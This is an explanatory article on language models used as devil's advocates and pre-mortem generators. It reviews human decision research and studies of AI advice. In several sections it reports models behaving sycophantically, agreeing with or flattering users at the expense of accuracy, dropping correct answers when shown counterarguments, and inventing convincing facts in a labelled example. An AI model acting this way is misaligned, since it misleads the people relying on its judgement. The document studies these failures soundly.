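# Language models as automated devil's advocates and pre-mortem generators

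## Devil's advocates, considering the opposite and pre-mortems before language models

An automated devil's advocate is a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to argue against a position. A pre-mortem generator is a language model instructed to assume that a plan has failed and explain why. People and organisations use both to look for weak points in a decision before they commit to it. Both practices are older than language models, and psychologists and management researchers spent decades testing the human versions. Their results are the best guide to what a machine version would have to do well.

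### Confirmation bias and the safety case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and favour evidence for what one already believes. Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1986) gathered examples from across psychology and concluded that a first guess has "a decided advantage in the judgment process". In their examples, people keep believing hypotheses after the evidence for them has been discredited, and mainly recall facts that fit their opinions. Researchers who ask people to write arguments measure a form of this called myside bias, in which people produce more arguments for their own side or rate those arguments more favourably.

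Suppose an engineer must decide whether an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, is ready for hospitals. She has worked on it for two years and thinks it is. The test log lists 400 clean runs and three unexplained stops. She counts the clean runs as evidence of safety, blames the stops on a faulty test rig, and orders a check of the rig. Every entry in the log is accurate, but if she had started out believing the pump was dangerous, she would have examined the three stops first and then asked whether the 400 runs covered the conditions in which a pump stops.

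Engineers in such fields often present their reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is also often called an assurance case. A top claim ("this pump is safe enough for adult wards") is supported by smaller claims about alarms, dosing and power supply, each supported by evidence such as test results. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in the case. "The rig never ran the pump on a low battery" is a defeater because, if true, it would undermine the inference from 400 test runs without a failure to reliable operation. "The pump might fail" is too vague to be a defeater because there is nothing specific to check.

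### Considering the opposite

The simplest remedy is to ask one person to think of reasons why their judgement may be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to one cause, people's failure to consider possibilities at odds with their current beliefs. Francis Bacon had noticed this failure first. If that is the cause, telling people to be fair should do little, because most think they already are, and the instruction doesn't give them a contrary possibility to consider.

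In two experiments with 150 people, Lord and colleagues compared prompting people to consider the opposite with telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment examined how people take in new evidence on a disputed social issue, and the other examined how they test a hunch about somebody's personality. In both, the prompt to consider the opposite corrected more of the bias.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer later gave a more exact account of the mechanism, using anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates toward it. In their model, an anchor brings to mind knowledge that agrees with it, so listing arguments against the anchor should bring to mind knowledge that doesn't. Experts in a real-world setting who listed such arguments showed a smaller anchoring effect. The method also works on factual guesses. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, describes an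 experiment in which Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to consider how their first answer might be wrong, then answer again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy by roughly ten times as much as combining the first answer with an ordinary second guess.

A person who considers the opposite can draw only on what she already knows. If the pump engineer has never heard of low-battery faults, telling her to consider the opposite won't make her think of one.

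### The devil's advocate and the real dissenter

A devil's advocate is a person (or now a model) assigned to argue against a position, regardless of personal belief. The advocate may know things the decision maker doesn't. The name comes from the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments on business-style decisions found that decision makers who received a devil's advocate's critique did better than those who received only an expert's recommendation.

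Assigned opposition beats none, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether it matches authentic dissent, in which someone really holds the opposing view. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one of her experiments. Each participant discussed a compensation case with other people whose arguments were preprogrammed. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In the dissent conditions a third, person B, argued for a high sum. Some participants understood that this was B's true opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts, and those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts that supported their original view.

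These participants did not know what the advocate really thought, so *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) varied what participants knew. Some groups did not know the advocate's own view, some knew that it contradicted the assigned position, and some knew that it agreed. The researchers also scored the quantity and quality of participants' solutions, a more useful measure than a list of thoughts. The authentic dissenter did better than all three kinds of advocate, surprisingly even the one who believed the assigned position. Something about assigning the role seems to make listeners feel less need to engage with the argument.

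Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that someone who truly disagrees with people stimulates their thinking, whereas they cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. This doesn't contradict Schwenk, who used groups that heard no opposition as the comparison. But it means that good arguments are only part of what makes dissent useful, and they are the easiest part to produce on demand.

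### The pre-mortem

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) blamed many project failures on people's reluctance to voice reservations during planning. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how professionals make decisions, designed the pre-mortem to make speaking up safe. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes writing down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally hold back as impolitic. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out one new reason until the list is complete. The project manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

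One of Klein's sessions was on software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on certain laptops in the field. The developers already had a fast shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Patty McDermott, of the American research organisation MITRE, saw Klein demonstrate the same reticence in an audience at a 2022 masterclass. Nobody spoke when he showed them the agenda and asked for comments, but people all over the room raised their hands when he then asked who had silently questioned it.

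The technique has a cognitive rationale as well as a social one. A person who is told that failure is certain has something definite to explain, and Klein cited one study to show that this helps. According to him, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found in 1989 that imagining an event as having already occurred "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

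Mitchell and her colleagues measured something more modest in 1989 than Klein's sentence claims, and Collins compares the two in *The premortem*. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The study did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the figure doesn't show how many were correct or how many real flaws in a plan a team would catch. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* misstates the result further by giving readers "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which on yes-or-no questions would be worse than random guessing.

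Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, came close to testing whether the extra reasons are any good. They had 64 business people, with 20 years' experience on average, write strategic plans from scenarios, once looking forward and once looking back as if the scenario had already happened. Looking back produced 15.0 planning statements per plan, 11% more than the 13.5 produced by looking forward. Two retired planning executives scored the statements, and neither the average score nor the number of statements that a firm could implement differed significantly. The planners imagined success rather than failure, so the study tests only the hindsight half of a pre-mortem. On this evidence, hindsight gives a longer list of about the same quality, which is useful if someone has time to review it.

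### Experiments on pre-mortems

Few studies have directly tested the whole technique. In one 2010 test, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, lists the five conditions: a pre-mortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, an open critique, and a control. By Collins's account, the pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. After the students proposed solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group. Dickinson overstates the first result by calling it a reduction in overconfidence, because nobody carried out the plan and there was no outcome to show how much confidence it deserved.

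In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who judged a university's plan for handling a security breach, a large effect by the usual convention (d = 0.81). In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who did the exercise alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. The sample is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result offers some encouragement for running a pre-mortem without a team.

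The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, assigned them at random to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the pre-mortem. All the teams received the same plan, to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and had 45 minutes to list risks and recommend changes. A panel of senior faculty, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Only risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality risks".

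The pre-mortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed better changes to the plan. Gallop and colleagues had based the scenario on a historical case in which the original planners missed certain rare and potentially catastrophic risks ("black swans"). When the panel checked each team's list for those risks, the pre-mortem teams had caught more of them. This is the closest the early literature comes to a test against real failures, but it used only one scenario, and 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Dickinson reports a result in the same direction from Ken Trotman and colleagues, who in 2009 gave 111 auditors from a large accounting firm a fraud-detection task. The pre-mortem outperformed brainstorming on both the number and the quality of the risks identified.

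Records from working sites are more plentiful but harder to interpret. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by contractors at US Department of Energy sites, covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each took about three hours, and together they identified 1,232 risks. Of the 425 risks that were entered in the projects' formal registers, 313 (74%) came from the pre-mortems and the rest from a later review of each project element. The pre-mortem always came first, though, so it gave participants the first chance to find the easy ones, and the report has no comparison group that started with another method.

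Identifying a risk does not always lead people to act on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on a year-long project. Teams named an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent them. Excessive complexity was among their main worries, but few teams scaled back their designs. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies with 2,345 people who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led them to blame the imagined failure on luck, the weather and other things outside their control, and it made them no more likely to act to improve their results. These people were thinking about their own individual performance, so the blame-shifting may be weaker in a team reviewing a shared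 plan.

### Why people wanted to automate the role

The human versions have drawbacks that software might avoid. They take time: the exercise at Savannah River occupied every specialist in the room for three hours. McDermott says a pre-mortem can take under 30 minutes, but somebody still has to gather the people. Objectors can also lose standing with the group, and the label "devil's advocate" seems to offer them little protection. Varol (2018), summarising research, reports that groups liked assigned advocates and authentic dissenters about equally well. Assigned advocates are also less effective than authentic dissenters at making people think.

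Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warn that news of a government pre-mortem may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy, and that participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay the plan. They ran theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record.

A language model has no career to protect and can object within seconds, as often as anyone likes. It doesn't address Miller and Rosenblum's worry about leaks, since its objections are in writing. The harder problem is that a model told to disagree is playing a role rather than arguing from conviction, and everyone who reads its output knows this. Nemeth's participants held more firmly to their original views when they knew the objector was playing a role. Researchers didn't know whether people would react the same way to a machine until they put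 models into group discussions.

An objector can also do harm, and researchers who study how people use AI advice track this with two proportions. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose a person gets AI advice on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the advice is right on 80 and wrong on 20. She follows 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 60%. She rejects 8 of the 80 right ones, so her under-reliance is 10%, and she ends up with 80 correct answers. If a critic then persuades her to reject all the advice, her over-reliance falls to zero, but her under-reliance rises to 100% and she gets only 20 questions right. The lower confidence that Veinott's and Keysor's students reported could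 reflect either better judgment or this kind of indiscriminate rejection.

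## How a language model is made to disagree

Language models tend to agree with their users, so anyone who wants objections from one has to work against its usual behaviour. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy when the model agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks "is this a good plan?" is likely to get a sycophantic answer, both because companies train models on human approval and because the question often reveals the answer the person hopes for.

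### Why models agree

Companies train assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer by how much people would like it. The company then adjusts the assistant to produce more high-scoring answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and the assistant learns to agree more.

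Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, each answer's probability changes like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly the training pushes for reward. Suppose a user holds a false belief and the model agrees with it 40% of the time before training. If agreeing earns a reward of 1, correcting the user earns 0, and β is 1, agreement rises to 64%. If the rewards are reversed, it falls to 20%. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would rise to about 3%, so rewarding agreement does the most harm where the model was already unsure.

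Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user had expressed a mistaken view. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting more strongly for high scores made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Commercial labs keep their reward models private, and those may be better or worse.

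*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) measured how much GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, defers to users. On three sets of two-option opinion questions, the model with no special instructions sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pushing a different answer to factual questions, only 59.6% of its final answers were correct. Instructions to judge claims on their merits, and to hold a position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason, raised that to 81.9%. The same instructions made almost no difference on a general knowledge test without such pressure.

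Their feedback test comes closest to reviewing a plan. When the user said "I really like" a piece of work, the default model's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Even with the stricter instructions, the figure was 65.2%.

Naveed and Fain also tested the model on people. In one study, 200 participants discussed policy questions with it, and in another, 198 used it for feedback on emails they had written. Each person got one of four versions: the default, the stricter "objective" one, or one of two told to be agreeable. In the discussions, people rated the objective version 3.73 out of 5 for trust, against 4.26 for the default, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. They changed their opinions about equally often with every version, and another model scored the emails as about equally good. A company that went by user ratings would therefore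 drop the version that best withstood pressure. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the model's tone.

### The opinion inside the question

In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a prompt's wording on sycophancy. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, and turned each into 11 versions with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them, and two of those models graded the answers for sycophancy. The models showed almost no sycophancy when answering plain questions but much more when responding to statements, and the more certain the user sounded, the more sycophantic the answers became. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than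 telling it not to be sycophantic.

The wording of a question affects how often a language model agrees. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) put 20 everyday decisions to 106 models and allowed only "yes" or "no" as a reply. On average, models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" (for a cat's name) 48% of the time, and to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. When the question listed both candidate names, the figure fell to 31%. "Is this a good plan?" resembles "Should I go with Luna?", because a model can approve the plan without comparing it to anything. Naming a rival plan in the question should make automatic approval less likely.

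When the user stated a preference by putting "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question, agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models. Many newer models resist a user who adds "right?" to the end of a sentence, but this resistance rarely extends to stated preferences. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less often when the user wrote "right?" but 48 points more often when the user claimed to have settled on the choice. Parikh allowed only one-word replies, so these figures don't measure how much a model would soften a longer review.

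Slanted questions can also make models less accurate. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, rewrote questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For example, they changed a question about whether science has proven that small doses of the food additive MSG are harmful into one about which health risks science has proven MSG to cause. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 64% of the original questions correctly and 59% of those that took the misconception for granted. Its accuracy fell to 57% or 52% on questions that requested evidence for only one side, depending on the side. A prompt to argue against a plan also requests evidence for only one side, so it could make a devil's advocate less accurate too.

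However, Llama 3.1 8B did no worse when a question assumed the misconception, and none of the three models' scores changed by more than about two points on questions with two answer choices. All three models were small and are now old. Kim and Torr's remedy, MoLaCE, adjusts the model's internal activity along a direction that separates slanted prompts from their opposites, then blends the results of several adjustments. It raised Mistral's worst score from 52% to 79%, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Having four copies of the same model debate did not help. Mistral answered 30% of questions correctly under all three wordings on its own, and 12% after debate.

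### Designing an objector

Anyone building an automated devil's advocate must first decide what it attacks. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and sorted the models' jobs into 17 roles. Models in the counterargument role usually need someone to register a decision first, so that there is something to oppose. The target may be the user's choice, another AI's recommendation, or the majority view in a group, as in the discussions that Chiang and colleagues ran. It can also be a single step in the reasoning, and a model given this narrower target is more likely to produce a defeater, a doubt specific enough to check. For example, a model told to attack the claim that an infusion pump is safe is more likely to give a general speech about medical devices than one told to attack the step from 400 clean test runs to safe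 use on a ward.

The model can raise an objection as an assertion or as a question. People can check an assertion such as "The wards will have no spare pumps" and find it false. A question such as "What will the wards use if a pump fails?" leaves the reader to work out the answer, and it can draw out knowledge that the model lacks. But people don't always welcome that work. Chappidi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a model gave users the reasoning but left them to calculate the answer, and many discarded its advice.

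A model's objections also depend on the evidence it is given. If it has only a plan, it can draw only on the plan's wording and on what it learned in training. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes a debating system that retrieves material from a database of claims and places it at the top of the prompt, before the instruction to challenge the user. For a pump design, the equivalent would be the test log and the fault reports. It is better to give the model the whole log, because a search for evidence against the pump will leave out the clean runs.

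The number of objections to request depends partly on how many the reader is willing to read. A model that must give ten will usually find ten, whether or not the plan has ten flaws, and Rollier and Turner's planners showed that a longer list isn't necessarily better. But stopping early can miss flaws. Hills found that ChatGPT named the familiar biases in a moral judgement first, and reached omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, only after he repeatedly asked how it could be wrong. A sensible compromise is to set a maximum and tell the model that it may return fewer, or none.

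Long lists of objections contain duplicates. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) gives an example from a debate about art, in which a model first argued that people can assess art objectively and later that they can evaluate it objectively. Software can catch such pairs by converting each sentence into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how close the sets are. This pair scored 0.997 out of a maximum of 1. The designer picks a cut-off, and for any pair that scores above it, the software merges the two objections or deletes one. If the cut-off is too low, the software will also merge objections that share a topic but need different fixes. The same paper describes a rule for preventing repeats, which is that each turn should add a new argument, example, causal mechanism, affected group or trade-off.

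The remaining choice is whether to show the model what the user thinks. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models, some of them recent, on 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 phrasings. Every model followed the opinions to some extent. "We think the answer is X" did the most harm, lowering average accuracy by 29 points to 28% when X was wrong. Attributing the opinion to ChatGPT swayed the models less than attributing it to an expert, and it hardly mattered whether the user claimed to be an expert.

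Sycophancy is a good reason to keep the user's view out of the prompt, but a model that never sees the user's reasons can't find the mistake in them. One solution is to ask for objections to the plan alone, then list the reasons in a separate session without saying whose they are. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" is not enough, because Dubois and colleagues found that it reduced sycophancy only slightly.

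### Asking a model to doubt itself

The simplest way to get an objection from a language model is to let it answer and then ask, "Could you be wrong?" Hills tried this on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, borrowing the idea from research on considering the opposite. He reasoned that a model has often been trained on the counter-evidence but doesn't include it until prompted, and that it can only criticise an answer once it has written one.

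He showed three cases. In one, ChatGPT had to assign words to either Sara or John, and gave Sara "home" and "children" and John "salary" and "career". After the follow-up question, it wrote that it had relied on gender stereotypes. Another case came from a medical test about the Glianorex, an organ the test's designers had made up. ChatGPT confidently chose an answer about a Glianorex disorder, but after the follow-up it wrote that the disorder appeared to be fictional. In the last case, it described as well established the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people with more options choose less or are less happy with their choice. It mentioned failed replications and critical reviews only after the follow-up. One review of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero.

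Hills ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and saw comparable behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Still, this is a demonstration, and he reported no accuracy scores. The first answer had something wrong with it in every case, so a model that produced "yes, I could be wrong" after every answer would have passed.

Asking a model whether it could be wrong may also lead it to abandon a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. The researchers told seven models to write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a fresh session, each model answered the same questions, and whenever it was right, the researchers showed it one of those arguments. The models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%, or 30% when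 told that it had written the argument itself. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped them keep their correct answers, and they supplied a ready-made argument, which Hills did not. Even so, it is safer to use "could you be wrong?" to collect points to check than to accept the revised answer.

### An illustration: one plan, two prompts

The plan, prompts and outputs below are invented, to show how the two kinds of prompt differ.

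A hospital will replace all 60 infusion pumps on its adult wards over one weekend in March. Nurses will watch a 20-minute training video beforehand. The supplier will collect the old pumps on Monday morning.

A neutral prompt might be "Compare this plan with replacing the pumps one ward at a time. Give the strengths and weaknesses of each." It includes an alternative and doesn't hint at which plan the user prefers. The output would typically include three points. Replacing all the pumps in a single weekend spares nurses from working with two kinds at once. Going ward by ward would reveal problems while most wards still had their old pumps. Nurses would benefit from hands-on practice in either case.

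An opposing prompt might read: "Argue against this plan. Give at most four objections, and say which part of the plan each one concerns." The output might be:

- The old pumps leave on Monday, so if the new ones develop a fault on Tuesday the wards will have nothing to fall back on.
- A video gives nurses no practice at clearing an alarm.
- Staff may resist the change.
- A hospital in Ohio reversed a similar weekend switch in 2023 after a series of dosing errors.

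The opposing prompt turned up the Monday collection, a real and easily fixed flaw that the comparison had missed, but left out the plan's main advantage. A manager who read only the objections might switch to the ward-by-ward plan without realising that nurses would then have to handle two kinds of pump for weeks.

### Faulty objections

Generated objections go wrong in a few recurring ways:

- Generic objections fit almost any plan. "Staff may resist the change" would apply just as well to new beds or a new rota, and it doesn't tell the manager what to look into.
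- Repeated objections make one problem look like several. If the list also warned about "a lack of contingency equipment", that would be the Monday collection again.
- Some objections depend on information that nobody has. A software update in three years' time might introduce a fault, but no one can find that out before March.
- Some rest on invented facts. The Ohio hospital doesn't exist, yet that objection has a place, a date and a consequence, and a hurried reader may well find it the most convincing of the four.

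Invented facts do the most harm because the usual advice to prefer specific objections makes them more attractive. Users can catch them by asking for a source and looking it up.

An objection with none of these faults may still exist only because somebody asked for it. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (2026) describes an essay-marking system that instructs one model to give only criticism, so it has to find weaknesses even in an excellent essay. Models are good at producing such criticism. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.1 knew the right answer to 89% of the questions and also wrote an argument for a wrong one. A fluent objection is therefore very weak evidence of a flaw.

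Judging the quality of the argument may not help either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports an experiment that recorded models' views on subjective questions before having them argue for or against those views. The models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view, but in direct comparisons the arguments against it received higher quality ratings. On this evidence, a well-argued objection could easily be one that the same model would reject if asked for its opinion.

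A second model with a different job can sort the objections. In *An LLM System for Autonomous Variational Quantum Circuit Design* (2026), a critic lists problems with a research idea, and an "advocate" decides which ones need a response, gives its reasons and revises the idea, for up to three rounds. However, the advocate is told to preserve the core of the idea, so it is biased too. A neutral reviewer with access to the evidence would be better for a plan that may deserve to be scrapped.

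Changing the plan and asking again also helps. Suppose the hospital adds that the supplier will leave 20 old pumps on site until June. If the model was responding to the plan, its objection about having nothing to fall back on should disappear or narrow to whether 20 is enough. A generic objection such as "Staff may resist the change" will probably remain.

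## Effects on one person's reliance on AI advice

An argument against an AI's recommendation can stop a person from following bad advice (over-reliance), but it can also lead them to reject good advice (under-reliance). Whether their decisions improve overall depends on the size of each effect and how often the AI is right.

Even when no devil's advocate raises objections, people often reject correct AI advice and accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases both unaided and with a language model's answer. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

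When the physicians thought that a source cited by the model supported its answer, they adopted 77% of the correct answers they had missed, compared with 34% when they saw no such support. But they resisted only 35% of the wrong answers, compared with 92% otherwise. An objection could instead make people doubt right and wrong answers alike, which would help only if there were enough wrong answers to reject.

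### When objections pay

Take a choice with two options, such as whether or not to approve an infusion pump. Let a be the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, and suppose that showing people objections cuts over-reliance by x and raises under-reliance by y. With only two options, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation ends up with the right answer, and anyone who rejects a right one ends up with the wrong answer. The average effect per decision is therefore:

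- gain = (1 − a) × x
- loss = a × y

Objections improve accuracy when the gain exceeds the loss, so when (1 − a)x > ay. Adding ax to both sides gives x > a(x + y), and so the condition is:

a < x ÷ (x + y)

Suppose objections cut over-reliance by 20 percentage points (x = 0.20) and raise under-reliance by 10 (y = 0.10). The break-even accuracy is then 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 67%, and the objections do net harm with any AI that is right more often than that. If the AI is 90% accurate, 100 decisions include 10 wrong recommendations and 90 right ones. The objections lead the person to reject 2 more of the wrong recommendations but also 9 more of the right ones, for a net loss of 7 correct decisions.

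| AI accuracy | Rescued per 100 decisions | Spoiled per 100 decisions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 60% | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 67% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 90% | 2 | 9 | −7 |

If an AI is 90% accurate, objections to its advice must be nine times as likely to make a person reject a wrong answer as a correct one just to break even. At 99% accuracy, they must be 99 times as likely. Objections that helped people use a mediocre model can therefore hurt people who use a better one, even if readers respond to them in the same way. A better model's remaining mistakes are probably also harder to spot, so readers would reject fewer of them and the objections would help even less.

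The formula treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but often they aren't. In the 90% example, objections prevent 2 mistakes and cause 9, so they are worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. Approving a dangerous pump could easily do that much more harm than delaying a safe one. The formula also needs care when there are three or more options, because a person can reject a wrong recommendation and then pick another wrong answer.

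### A devil's advocate for every choice

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, tested an AI devil's advocate on 140 people, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People in a pilot had managed about 80% on their own. The researchers used one AI that was 90% accurate and another that was 65% accurate, and told participants which figure applied. Participants chose a category, saw what the AI had to offer, and chose again. The AI had one of three roles:

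- The recommender named the category that the AI rated most likely and highlighted words for and against it.
- The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as plausible, but recommended neither.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice, and marked one alternative to consider. It did this even when the AI's own prediction matched the participant's choice.

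The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With the weaker AI, it led to significantly less over-reliance than the recommender (p < 0.05). With the stronger AI, it led to significantly less over-reliance than the analyser (p < 0.01), but significantly more under-reliance than the recommender (p < 0.001).

The effect on final accuracy depended on how good the AI was, much as the formula predicts. With the stronger AI, people did best with the recommender, which beat both the devil's advocate (p < 0.05) and the analyser (p < 0.001). With the weaker AI, they did best with the analyser, though its lead was significant only over the devil's advocate (p < 0.001). Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, and with the stronger AI they found it more demanding and complicated than the analyser.

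Ma and colleagues report p-values but no effect sizes, so their results show the direction of the trade-off but not its break-even point. The groups were small, with just over 20 people each. The stronger AI was 90% accurate and got only 2 of 20 news items wrong, so its over-reliance scores are based on those two items.

The experiment also differs from reading arguments against an AI's recommendation. People who had the devil's advocate never saw a recommendation, only objections to their own first choice. "Over-reliance" here means that a person's final answer was wrong on an item that the AI also got wrong. The objections were highlighted words, which the researchers produced with an older technique for explaining text classifiers. A paragraph from a modern language model would probably be more persuasive, but that could increase both effects.

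### Arguments for both answers

A devil's advocate that attacks every choice gives the reader no way to tell a good choice from a bad one. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried giving people the case for each answer, partly because of earlier research on considering the opposite. They were studying scalable oversight, or how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In their first study, 192 people answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Most participants knew little about any of these subjects, and their first answers were right only 55% of the time.

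For each of four questions, participants gave an answer and a probability, discussed the question with GPT-3.5 (March 2023 version), and then gave a final answer and probability. Half of the participants also read two model-written arguments before the discussion, one for each answer. The researchers had chosen each person's questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, answered exactly three of the four correctly.

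Recchia and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives to that answer. The average movement was 1.07 for people who read the arguments and 1.60 for people who didn't, so the arguments made people defer less. Someone who started at 50% would move to about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

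The arguments did not clearly make people more accurate. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Asking the model once and copying its answer would have scored 75%, which is significantly better than people did without the arguments but not significantly better than they did with them.

Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), and they found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, and each person saw only one question that the model had got wrong.

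Across both groups, people reached the right answer on 72 questions that the model had originally got wrong, but some of these correct answers had little to do with skilled judgement. In 20 of these conversations, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong.

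The arguments made people's stated probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them. People without the arguments were more confident in the model, and because it was right three times out of four, their confidence usually improved their scores. With a less accurate model, the same confidence could have given them the worse score.

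A newer trial found a much larger benefit from seeing several sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked people to report illegal social media posts and choose the German legal provision each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale. Another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Everyone in these groups handled one post where the AI's help was correct and one where it pointed to the wrong provision.

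When the AI was wrong, 74.0% of people who saw both sides chose the right provision, compared with 46.0% of people who saw one suggestion. When the AI was right, the figures were 82.0% and 86.7%. These are percentages of correct final answers, so the formula applies even though there were more than two options. With x = 0.28 and y = 0.047, the break-even accuracy is about 86%.

The break-even figure is uncertain because the 4.7-point loss was not statistically significant. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 17 points to a small gain. If the loss were 17 points, the break-even would drop to about 62%. If there were no loss, showing both sides would help with any AI that made mistakes.

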